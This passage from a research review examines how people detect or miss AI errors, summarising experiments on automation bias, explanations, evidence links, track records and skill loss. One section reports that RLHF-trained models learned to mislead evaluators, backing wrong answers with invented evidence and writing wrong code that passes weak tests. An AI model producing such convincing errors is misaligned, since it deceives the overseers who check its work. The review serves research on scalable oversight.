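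The same problem affects the study's best overall result. When the AI decided the high-confidence sentences and a majority vote of people given evidence decided the other 280, accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the voters were unaided. But the unaided votes came from the first wave, while the votes with evidence came from a later experiment open to everyone who had taken part before. In the last wave, when both groups worked at the same time, accuracy was 90.5% with evidence and 90.3% without. Evidence may be most useful to people who are not yet good at finding it themselves.

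### Looking for evidence after seeing the answer

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) found that people became more confident in an AI's wrong answers after researching the questions online. The experiment was about scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Over several weeks, 106 hired freelancers answered 48 two-option questions on surgery, contract law, the law of evidence, and Lojban, an artificial language. For each question, participants estimated how likely each option was, read an answer and argument from OpenAI's GPT-4, and gave a new estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using other AI tools, and gave a final estimate. They knew that the AI was right "most of the time, but not all of the time"; its accuracy was 75%.

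Reading GPT-4's answer made participants more confident in it. Doing their own research then made them more confident still, even when the answer was wrong. This was also true in the second wave of the experiment, when participants earned an extra $15 for almost every correct answer.

Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favor information that supports existing beliefs. They suggest that participants became more confident in the AI's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims. This could have happened on a question that asked which of two Lojban sentences better translates "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". GPT-4 went through the sentences phrase by phrase and chose between them based on the meaning of one verb. A participant who looked up the other words and found them correctly translated would have confirmed most of the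 argument without checking that verb.

Alternatively, the web itself may have been misleading on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. In that case, people might have moved towards the wrong answer even without seeing the AI's argument. A group that did the same research without AI could have settled this, but the experiment's no-AI group had only ten people, and the paper does not report their results separately for the questions GPT-4 got wrong.

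The ten people who worked without AI averaged 73%, about the same as the two groups that saw GPT-4's answers (73% and 74%). But their scores varied more, ranging from 50% to 90% with a standard deviation of 12 points, compared with 4 to 6 points in the groups that saw the answers. Two of the ten outscored all 106 people who had seen the answers. Seeing the answers seems to have moved people's scores towards GPT-4's own accuracy of 75%, whether they would have done better or worse alone, but ten people are too few to be sure of this.

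One of the two groups with AI also received a list of research questions written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer. The list did not improve their accuracy, and in the first wave of the experiment they did slightly worse than the group without it. Experts judged that only about 40% of the questions were likely to help a non-expert.

### Arguments for both answers

In an earlier experiment in the same paper, 192 online participants each answered four questions on similar topics. They could discuss each question with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. The model had answered three of each participant's four questions correctly when asked directly beforehand. Half the participants first read two arguments written by the model, one for each option.

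Participants who had read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, and the planned tests showed no significant benefit. They were significantly more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong, but Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating.

Opposing arguments also helped in the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, when compared with a single full output. People who saw two opposing outputs avoided most of the loss that the single output caused on cases where the AI was wrong. Opposing arguments neither helped nor hurt compared with no AI output, but everyone in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues could talk to the model, so the comparison with a single output is the closest equivalent to theirs.

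The studies disagree about whether showing opposing arguments makes people less accurate when the AI is right. In the fact-checking study, it eliminated the 13- to 15-point gain that a single output gave in those cases. The display with opposing arguments contained twice as much text as the next longest, and the researchers suspect that people stopped reading it. Recchia and colleagues found no such loss of accuracy, although people who read both arguments gave less accurate probabilities because they were less confident in a model that was usually right. Opposing arguments seem to weaken the influence of an AI's answer without much helping people tell which argument is better.

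Participants did sometimes catch the model's errors in conversation. They correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions the model had originally got wrong. In 20 of those 72 conversations, the model switched to the right answer on its own, so participants had no error to detect. In another 40, participants got the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways. The researchers warn that this strategy would fail against a model whose mistaken claims are consistent with one another.

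### Links, explanations and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) separated the effects of explanations and sources in an experiment with 308 people. Participants answered factual questions with help from an invented assistant called Theta, which was right half the time. Theta always gave an answer, sometimes with a paragraph of explanation, three links to web pages, or both. The explanations came from ChatGPT and the links from the AI search engine Perplexity. The researchers chose questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot test.

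| Shown with the answer | Correct on AI-right cases | Correct on AI-wrong cases |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Links | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Links made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. With the answer alone, people accepted more wrong answers (78.2%) than right ones (67.2%), presumably because the wrong answers to these questions sounded more plausible. That gives a d′ of about −0.33. Adding an explanation raised it to about −0.17, and adding links to about +0.15.

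As in the fact-checking study, evidence helped when the AI was right and did not hurt when it was wrong, and adding an explanation removed much of the evidence's benefit when the AI was wrong. These results also show that evidence can help even when the AI's answer is on the screen. That is harder to reconcile with the results for the freelancers, whose research strengthened their belief in wrong answers. The type of question may explain the difference. One of Theta's questions was whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, which two numbers on a linked page could settle. People are unlikely to find a web page that shows which of two newly written Lojban sentences is the better translation.

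However, links alone are not always the best choice. People shown both links and an explanation scored 6.5 points higher than people shown only links when the AI was right, and 8.7 points lower when it was wrong. If people responded the same way to a more accurate assistant, showing both would produce more correct answers overall once the assistant was right more than about 57% of the time. Most current systems would pass that threshold on ordinary factual questions.

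Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When the answer was wrong, people who opened a link were right 37.0% of the time and people who had links but didn't open them were right 24.2% of the time, compared with 19.5% when there were no links. Since people chose whether to click, those who did may already have been more careful or more suspicious.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, Theta's explanation that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million. People were right 30.3% of the time when the explanation was contradictory and 16.7% when it was consistent. So contradictions helped, but people still gave the wrong answer about 70% of the time when the explanation itself contained evidence against it. However, the contradictions arose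 by accident, and the three questions involved may have been easier for other reasons.

### Putting the evidence on the same screen

People may open more evidence if opening it takes less effort. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people saw eight factual claims, each with an AI's prediction of whether it was true, the AI's certainty, and two documents that opened within the same window. The AI was right on half the claims. About two thirds of the participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none.

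The researchers also varied the explanation. One group read why the AI had reached its verdict, another read why the AI was certain or uncertain, and a third saw no real explanation. Participants chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. They used 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the incorrect ones, with no significant difference between the three groups. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations do not necessarily cause over-reliance when people have the evidence available.

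The data are also compatible with a modest increase in over-reliance. People used 39.5% of the incorrect predictions when they read an explanation of the verdict and 35.5% when they read none. A rough 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from −4 to 12 points. This range includes the 4.6-point increase that Kim and colleagues found when they added an explanation to a wrong answer, so the two studies may not disagree. Explanations also changed how people used the evidence. Participants who saw no explanation were much more likely to open all of the documents (83%, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups).

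Every group had access to the documents, so the experiment did not measure how much the documents helped. Choosing "do more research" is also different from detecting an error, because a person might choose it when the AI's prediction is correct but they are unsure about it. The researchers adopted this option after a small trial in which people had to decide whether each claim was true. Those people concentrated on the documents and paid little attention to the AI, which might be good in a real fact-checking office but makes it difficult to study how people respond to the AI.

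### How much of an explanation people read

An explanation can influence people who barely look at it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases. When the AI disagreed with their first choice, participants switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong.

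To test attention, some explanations included a hidden instruction to choose the option that the AI had not suggested. The instruction was missed by 87% of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check. Participants who decided within a few seconds were about as accurate as those who took longer, which counts against the researchers' first explanation, that people were not taking the task seriously. The hidden instruction had appeared on an easy case where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, and participants spent about half as long on the AI's output when it agreed with them as when it disagreed. If this is typical, people pay the least attention to explanations when they and the AI have made the same mistake, which is when they most need to notice a flaw.

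The form of the explanation seemed to matter as well. Every explanation showed which facts about a student had most influenced the prediction, using highlighting, a bar chart or written text. Text was the most persuasive for people with no experience of AI, who switched to 76.7% of the right suggestions and 73.3% of the wrong ones. People with AI experience who read text explanations switched to 51.1% of the right suggestions and 36.9% of the wrong ones. The researchers did not test these differences statistically. They also collected the data on text and charts in a second round, with a different AI model, so any differences from highlighting or no explanation may partly reflect those changes.

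*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) found that the explanations people like are not necessarily the ones that help them. In its experiment, 136 people judged an AI's answers to questions about short texts, and half of the answers were wrong. People who trusted the AI more, and were more satisfied with its explanations, tended to perform worse. People scored highest with the explanations they rated lowest, although performance did not differ significantly between types of explanation. Distrust helps more when an AI is wrong half of the time than when it is more accurate. Similarly, in the later experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Spillner and colleagues, explanations that people found convincing raised acceptance of wrong answers too.

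### Training a model to win approval

Training could make an AI's errors more convincing than those discussed so far, which were convincing only by accident. Many language models learn partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the first model is trained to produce answers that score well. This makes errors that people notice rarer, because they score low, but it does not discourage errors that people miss, which score high.

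Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 answers. Half are obvious errors, which people notice 80% of the time, and half are subtle errors, which they notice 20% of the time. At first, people catch 50 of the 100. If training removes each kind of error at the rate people notice it, 10 obvious and 40 subtle errors remain. The model makes half as many errors, but people catch only 16 of the remaining 50, or 32%. After a second round, 34 errors remain and people catch about 24% of them. The catch rate falls because the remaining errors are mostly subtle ones, even though people's ability to judge has not changed and the model has no intent to deceive.

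Worse, training could also teach a model new ways to make wrong answers look right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having people evaluate two small language models before and after RLHF. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it.

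After training, people approved of the models' output more often, by 6 to 9 percentage points for the passages and 14 points for the programs, but the output was hardly any more correct. The researchers tested whether errors had become harder to detect by looking only at questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. On the passages, the share of wrong answers that people approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one version of the training and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. On the programs, it rose by about 18 points. Because the questions were the same, a change in difficulty cannot explain the increase.

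The trained question-answering model supported its wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with consistent but untrue arguments. The trained programming model wrote programs that were harder to read and that passed the evaluators' tests despite being wrong. The researchers had not told either model to mislead anyone, but they had based the programming model's reward on only the two simplest tests for each problem, to imitate how people check programs. The experiment therefore demonstrates what happens when training relies on weak checks, but it is a poor guide to how often this happens in commercial models, whose developers can use stronger checks.

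The short time limits may also have made the errors harder to catch. The later research by Recchia and colleagues suggests that more time is not always enough, since 20 minutes of searching left people more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. But that experiment did not compare a model before and after training, so it cannot show whether training made those answers more convincing.

Outputs can also be selected for approval after training. In the fact-checking study, Jain and colleagues had dozens of usable outputs for each sentence. They considered only those that reached the most common verdict and displayed the one that a model trained on human raters' preferences scored highest. When the verdict was wrong, people therefore saw the argument for it that the model predicted raters would like best. The study had no group that saw a randomly chosen argument, so it is unknown how much this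 selection added to the 16-point loss on cases where the AI was wrong.

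## Whether a run of correct decisions hides the next error

The explanations for missed errors so far have concerned the current case, but people also bring their experience of earlier cases. If an AI has always been right, they may check its next answer less closely. Researchers sometimes rely on this, as in the mammography experiment, where the AI's first ten suggestions were correct and won radiologists' confidence. But a run of correct answers is also evidence that the AI is reliable, so it is reasonable to become somewhat less suspicious.

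### How much trust a correct run justifies

Suppose a person knows nothing about an AI and treats every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. An AI with error rate e gets n cases right in a row with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, so each correct answer makes high error rates less plausible. Weighting every possible rate by this probability and taking the average gives

expected error rate after n correct answers = 1 / (n + 2)

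For a person who starts with no knowledge of the AI's accuracy, the expected error rate is 50% before the AI has answered anything, 14.3% after five correct answers and 4.5% after 20. In the earlier example, a one-minute check that finds half of all errors saved time only when the error rate was above 10%. The expected rate falls to that threshold after eight correct answers. After 20, checking another answer takes a minute and saves 0.45 minutes on average. If the 21st answer is wrong, the person will probably miss the error, but they were still right to stop checking.

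A single error raises the number of correct answers the person needs to reach the 10% threshold from eight to 17. After n correct answers and one wrong one, the expected error rate is 2 / (n + 3), which is 25% when n is five and 8.7% when n is 20.

People seldom start out so ignorant. Someone who has heard that an AI is very reliable, and expects it to be wrong 5% of the time, is in the same position as someone who started out ignorant and has seen 18 correct answers. Seeing five more correct answers would lower their estimate to 4%, and seeing 20 more instead of five would lower it to 2.5%. For them, a long run of correct answers lowers the estimate only a little more than a short run does.

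The calculation also assumes that people know which answers were correct and that the next case resembles the earlier ones. Even if both assumptions hold, it gives only an average error rate, so it cannot show which answer to doubt.

### Automated aids that fail after working well

Psychologists studied this problem in cockpits and control rooms long before language models. They call it complacency when people monitor an automated system too little because it usually works. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 40 people steer and manage fuel in a flight simulation while an automated system watched for malfunctions. Participants had to catch the malfunctions it missed. The system's reliability stayed high, stayed low, or alternated between the two every ten minutes.

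After about 20 minutes, people detected far fewer of the system's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently whether or not its reliability varied. It therefore seems that people could spot the failures but had turned their attention to other work. Some of the constant systems were unreliable, so people may have missed failures more because the system's reliability was predictable than because it had a good track record.

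A more direct test varies the number of correct answers before an error. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) did this with 88 engineering students who supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid gave a diagnosis, which the student could confirm immediately or first check against tank levels, flow rates and graphs. All the students had learned to diagnose faults without the aid and had passed a test. They knew the aid was reliable but not perfect, and the researchers had warned them to check every diagnosis.

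The aid gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses before a wrong one at the end of the session. Half of the students had also seen it give a wrong diagnosis at the beginning. The table shows how many of the 22 students in each group made a commission error, meaning they acted on the final wrong diagnosis.

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier wrong diagnosis | 6 (27.3%) | 3 (13.6%) |
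| One earlier wrong diagnosis | 0 | 2 (9.1%) |

The number of correct diagnoses made no significant difference. Among students who had not seen an earlier failure, fewer followed the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after five, the opposite of what complacency would cause. But the groups are too small to settle the question. A rough 95% confidence interval for the longer run's effect on the share of students who followed the wrong diagnosis ranges from a decrease of 37 percentage points to an increase of 10.

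Seeing the AI fail earlier mattered more. Nine of the students who had not seen it fail (20.4%) followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with two of those who had (4.5%). This difference is statistically significant, but it rests on few people, and an exact test for small samples gives a p-value only just below 0.05.

The early failure also had a lasting effect on how thoroughly students checked the aid. In the two groups with 20 correct diagnoses, students who saw the failure trusted the aid much less afterwards, and their trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Even as their trust returned, they looked up 97.4% of the readings needed to verify each correct diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for students who had seen no failure.

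Reichenbach and colleagues also examined why 11 students had followed the final wrong diagnosis. Six had skipped some of the readings they needed. Four had opened all of them but could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these four remembered a normal nitrogen flow when the display had shown a much lower one. The other student had noticed the contradictory readings but discounted them, and he could not clearly explain why. Of the 77 students who caught the error, only four could not recall everything they had checked.

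*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports on the same 88 students and on another experiment with an unaided baseline. In that experiment, 42 students used one of three versions of the aid and received 18 correct diagnoses before a wrong one. Eighteen of the 42 (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis. The fault was not especially hard to diagnose, since 13 of the 14 students who worked on it without an aid identified it correctly.

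Eleven of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed. They seem to have been checking the readings out of habit. Students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading once the readings contradicted the aid, while those who missed it spent about the same time as before. Counting how often people check an AI's answers may therefore overstate how well they are supervising it.

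This experiment does not show how much the 18 correct diagnoses contributed, because no group saw the wrong diagnosis first. Error rates also differed between the two experiments, although conditions were similar. With the most automated version of the aid, five of 14 students followed the wrong diagnosis after 18 correct ones, compared with three of 22 after 20 correct ones in the other experiment.

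Seeing one kind of failure may not prepare people for another. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested 23 engineering students on an earlier version of the same simulation. During training, about half used an aid that raised no alarm for two of ten faults. The others heard that the aid could fail but did not see it happen. In the main session, the aid twice failed to raise an alarm and later gave a wrong diagnosis.

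The first time the aid was silent, 80% of the students who had only heard about failures did not notice the fault in time, compared with 18.2% of those who had seen failures in training. The second time, the figures were 22.2% and 18.2%, so one failure during the session may have been enough to make the first group more careful. But when the aid then gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of all the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues conclude that people learn to distrust a particular function of an aid, and that training should include failures of each function.

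Relying on an aid could also leave people less able to manage without it. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* by giving people an aid that worked perfectly for several trials and then either disappeared or gave wrong advice. When the aid disappeared, people were slower and somewhat less accurate but still did fairly well. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy much more, so most of the harm seems to have come from the advice rather than from being less able to work without it.

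### Track records with and without outcome feedback

In the experiments by Reichenbach and colleagues and by Manzey and colleagues, students soon learned whether a diagnosis had been right, because the alarm light stayed red after a wrong repair. People who ask a chatbot for information often don't find out whether its answer was right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to test how much this feedback matters, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*

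Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model, and could change their answers. The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for, whether or not it was right. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. It agreed with the participant's answer in two of those four. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer.

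The table shows how often the adviser changed people's minds in that final conversation. The adviser argued for a false answer in about half of these conversations in Experiments 1, 2 and 4, and in all of them in Experiment 3.

| Experiment and adviser | Outcome feedback | Always right before | Right half of the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, GPT-4.5 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
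| 2, GPT-4.5 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, GPT-4.5 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, GPT-4.5 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3, one-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3, one-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4, GPT-5 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, another person | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In Experiment 1, 123 students learned the true answer after every conversation. When an assistant that had always been right argued for a false answer, it persuaded people 96% of the time. There were only 24 such conversations, all about questions on which the participants had been especially unsure. Their average confidence on the final questions was 21 out of 100, and the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched answers by chance. The 96% figure is therefore a poor guide to how easily a reliable AI can talk people out of things they know.

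Even after four confirmed errors in a row, the assistant still changed people's minds 61% of the time, although they rated their willingness to follow its advice in a real situation at only 2.5 out of 7. They had little confidence in the assistant, but also little confidence in their own answers.

Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students and no outcome feedback. The assistant was now about equally persuasive whether it had been right every time (90%) or wrong every time (89%). The students resisted many of the individual errors but did not become more suspicious of the assistant. When it disagreed with them in the first four conversations, it changed their minds 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% of the time if it was always wrong.

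The clearest evidence that a run of correct answers can hide an error comes from Experiment 3, which randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. The final question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95 out of 100 on average), and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. An assistant that had always been right until then talked 67% of students out of their correct answer if they had received feedback, and 38% if they had not.

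The 29-point difference is at least two and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Correct answers made the next error harder to resist when people knew that the earlier answers had been correct. The feedback also told students that two of their own confident answers were wrong, which may have made them trust their own judgment less. But students whose assistant had always been wrong were told the same thing about their own answers, and only 21% of them gave up their correct answer.

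Without feedback, the assistant that had always been wrong persuaded 48% of students and the one that had always been right persuaded 38%, a difference that was not significant. The pattern was similar when the adviser gave only a one-line hint stating the supposedly correct answer. The hints were much less persuasive than conversations, but with feedback, people still followed them more often when the adviser had a good record than when it had a bad one.

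In Experiment 4, 263 adults discussed the questions with GPT-5 or another participant, and all received feedback. GPT-5 changed people's minds 90% of the time after four right answers and 55% of the time after a mixed record. A good record did not make human advisers significantly more persuasive, perhaps because many could not explain even a correct answer convincingly.

It is less certain that a good record raises trust above where it started. GPT-5 persuaded people 83% of the time in their first conversation and 90% in their last, but the rise was not significant. The comparison is unfair, though, because GPT-5 was right more often in the first conversations. When the comparison used first conversations in which GPT-5 was right about half of the time, the rise was from 74% to 90% and just reached significance (p = 0.041). Another way of adjusting for the imbalance gave a weaker result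 (p = 0.098).

Jones and colleagues conclude that people mostly start with high trust in language models and lose it when they see errors. That would also explain why 20 correct diagnoses had no more effect than five in the spacecraft simulation, where the students had heard from the start that the aid was reliable. If people already expect an AI to be right, more correct answers can't change their expectations much.

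These experiments involved five short conversations with an assistant that deliberately defended false answers, and participants earned nothing extra for being right. People might learn more from months of use, or from errors that affect them.

### Visible errors, stated accuracy and rare mistakes

People respond to errors they can see, but sometimes only weakly. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning $0.50 for each success. The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

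If the tool had kept failing at the same rate, a chance to use it would have been worth $0.45 at the lowest error rate, $0.35 at the middle one and $0.25 at the highest. That is a drop of 20 cents, but bids fell by only six. Participants also had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so doubts about their own ability may have kept their bids low however many errors they had seen. Errors on simple diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than errors on complex ones. The experiment measured willingness to use the tool, and people who are less keen to use an AI are not necessarily better at noticing its mistakes.

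Long experience may change little if people never learn the true answers. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* by Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), 377 people estimated the probability that the person in each of 160 photographs was over 21. An AI then told them which was more likely, over 21 or under 21, and they could revise their estimate before moving on without learning the true answer. The AI was right on 76.3% of the photographs. Participants' estimates were on the correct side of 50% for 61.8% of photographs before they saw the AI's recommendation and 66.2% afterwards.

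How far people moved towards the AI's recommendation did not change noticeably over the 160 photographs. The researchers also examined what happened after a recommendation that probably seemed wrong to the participant, because it contradicted a firm belief and the participant barely moved towards it. People appeared to respond slightly less to the next recommendation, but the effect almost disappeared with statistical controls.

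Telling people how accurate the AI is does not seem to be a good substitute for feedback. Kovach and colleagues told half of their participants the AI's accuracy, including separate figures for people over and under 21. These participants revised their estimates much as the others did. Afterwards, they estimated the AI's accuracy at 68.2% on average, almost the same as the 67.0% estimated by participants who weren't told.

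Stated accuracy also had little effect on performance in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* by Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), which used the same kind of face-matching task as their experiments on delayed advice. In the first experiment, 94 people compared 192 pairs of photographs. They saw an AI's verdict on three quarters of the pairs and believed the verdicts came from three systems. The researchers described one system as 95% accurate and another as 70% accurate, and gave no figure for the third. All the verdicts actually came from a single model that was right about 93% of the time. People's accuracy did not differ significantly between the three descriptions.

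People might stop looking for errors if errors are rare enough. The second experiment by Kokje and colleagues comes close to testing this. The two photographs showed different men in 50%, 10% or 5% of the pairs, depending on the condition. When such pairs were rare, the 78 participants became more inclined to answer that the photographs matched, but their overall accuracy did not change significantly. However, the AI was wrong on three of the 40 pairs in every condition, so the experiment did not test how people respond when AI errors are rare.

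In an experiment by Fysh and Bindemann (2018), which Kokje and colleagues describe, people first completed a round in which every AI prediction was correct and received feedback on their own performance. They then relied on the predictions more and made more mistakes when the AI was wrong. This matches the later result from Experiment 3 by Jones and colleagues, where a good track record did the most harm when feedback had confirmed it.

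### Rejecting more advice or rejecting the right advice

Seeing an AI make a mistake may help people tell its right answers from its wrong ones, or it may only make them accept fewer of both. Suppose an AI gets 95 out of 100 cases right, and a person accepts 95% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. They catch one of the five errors and reject about five right answers. After seeing the AI make an error, they become warier and accept only 87% of its right answers. If they are no better at telling right from wrong (d′ stays the same), they will accept about 63% of the wrong ones. They now catch about one more error but reject seven or eight more right answers, so on a task with two options their overall accuracy falls.

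Experiment 1 by Jones and colleagues provides some evidence on this, because the assistant argued for the right answer in about half of the final conversations. The table shows how often it changed people's minds, calculated from the published rates. The bottom row is approximate because several combinations of counts fit those rates.

| Assistant's record in the first four conversations | Persuaded when it was right | Persuaded when it was wrong |
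|---|---|---|
| Always right | 94% (15 of 16) | 96% (23 of 24) |
| Right half of the time | 87% (20 of 23) | 71% (15 of 21) |
| Always wrong | 40% to 50% | about 75% |

After four wrong answers from the assistant, people were much less willing to accept a right one. They also rejected more wrong answers than people whose assistant had always been right, but this increase was smaller. Seeing errors therefore seems to have made people more suspicious but no more discerning. The researchers had instead expected an unreliable assistant to make people consider each claim more carefully, which should have given its right answers an advantage.

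Only the people who had seen a mixed record accepted right answers more often than wrong ones. Jones and colleagues suggest that these people had to judge each claim for themselves because they couldn't tell from the record whether to trust the answers. Measured by changes in confidence, the advantage of right answers over wrong ones was significantly larger after a mixed record than after a consistently bad one. Measured by changes of mind, the difference narrowly missed significance. With around 20 people in each cell and many comparisons, the result could easily be due to chance.

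The face-matching experiment on stated accuracy shows a similar shift in people's willingness to accept the AI's verdicts. Telling participants the AI was 70% accurate rather than 95% multiplied their odds of a correct decision by 0.83 when the AI was right and by about 1.4 when it was wrong. The difference between these effects was statistically significant, but a general reluctance to accept the AI's verdicts would also produce it. By a rough calculation, any improvement in telling right verdicts from wrong ones could easily be due to chance.

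The spacecraft simulation is more encouraging, because extra suspicion led students who had seen an early failure to check more of the readings, which showed clearly whether a diagnosis was right. Reichenbach and colleagues do not report how often students rejected correct diagnoses, so we can't be sure that the students became more selective. But in the other experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students with an aid repaired almost 100% of the faults correctly when its diagnoses were right, so checking evidently did not lead them to reject many correct diagnoses.

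People talking to a language model about a physics puzzle had no readings to consult. They could compare its argument only with what they already knew, which helped when they were confident. Jones and colleagues combined conversations from all four experiments in which the assistant's record gave no clue to whether it was now right. They estimate that the assistant's right answers were about 17 points more persuasive than its wrong ones when people had been 90% confident in their own answer, but only about one point more when they had been 50% confident. Confidence offered limited protection, though, because 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

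## What people learn from an AI's decisions

Correct decisions might also help people catch errors by teaching them the task. Someone who reads 50 correct verdicts on used cars could learn what a fair price looks like, and then recognize a bad verdict without help. They could also learn about the AI, for example that it misjudges old cars with new engines.

Learning the task and learning the AI's weaknesses require different examples. Correct answers can teach the task because they show which features go with which answer. But someone who has seen only correct answers has no reason to doubt the AI more on, for example, old cars than new ones. To learn where the AI fails, people need to see incorrect answers and know that they are incorrect.

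Such failures can be slow to appear. Suppose an AI always fails on one type of case, which makes up 5% of cases. Someone who sees 20 random cases, and learns the true answer to each, has a 64% chance of seeing at least one failure and a 26% chance of seeing two or more, the fewest that could reveal a pattern. If people don't learn the true answers, the AI's wrong answers look the same as its right ones, and people may learn from both.

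### Learning from an AI that is always right

*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) tested whether people learn a task from correct advice. Participants answered 24 questions about which of two meals contained more fat, protein, fiber or carbohydrate. The questions came in sets of three, and each set depended on one fact, such as that avocados are high in fat. Participants answered the first and third questions in each set alone and had help from a simulated AI with the second. The AI was always correct, although participants were told that it was sometimes wrong.

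The researchers scored improvement from the first question as a share of the possible improvement, so 0 means no change and 1 means a perfect score. They compared the AI's help with two kinds of feedback that didn't come from an AI. One told people only whether their answer to the second question was right, and the other added the same explanation the AI gave.

| AI help on the second question | Improvement with AI | Improvement afterwards | Afterwards, right/wrong feedback only | Afterwards, feedback with explanation |
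|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Own answer first, then the AI's answer and explanation | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation only | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

Each row is a separate experiment with between 221 and 268 participants. All three forms of help improved people's answers while the help was available, but only the explanation without an answer taught them significantly more than being told "right" or "wrong". A repeat of that experiment gave the same result. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people who saw only the explanation had to work out which meal it favored, while people who saw the answer could skip that step. Making people answer before they saw the advice did not help them learn more, even though it made them think about the question first.

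No single experiment compared the explanation alone with the explanation plus an answer, and the display also drew more attention to the explanation when it appeared alone. People who enjoy effortful thinking learned more from the explanation (0.39) than people who do not (0.26). The third question came within the same short session, so it is unclear how long the learning lasted. The experiments measured only knowledge of nutrition. Learning that avocados are fatty should help someone reject incorrect advice about them, but the experiments could not test this because the AI never made a mistake.

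### Unaided skill after using AI

Later experiments have tested people who could ask a language model for help with a whole task. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to complete two short tasks using a Python library that was new to them. They randomly gave half the developers an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write correct code for both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

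The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.01), and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors in code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned to compare types of question, but they plausibly suggest that developers without AI did better on these because they ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves.

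How developers used the assistant seems to matter. Seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65% on the quiz. Four who had it write all their code averaged 39%, and four who repeatedly had it fix or check their code averaged 24%. These groups are tiny. The developers also chose how to use the assistant, so those who scored higher may have been more interested in learning from the start.

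The debugging questions are a closer test of error detection than a nutrition test is, because a developer who can't find a bug in a quiz is unlikely to find one in an assistant's code. But the experiment did not test whether developers caught the assistant's mistakes.

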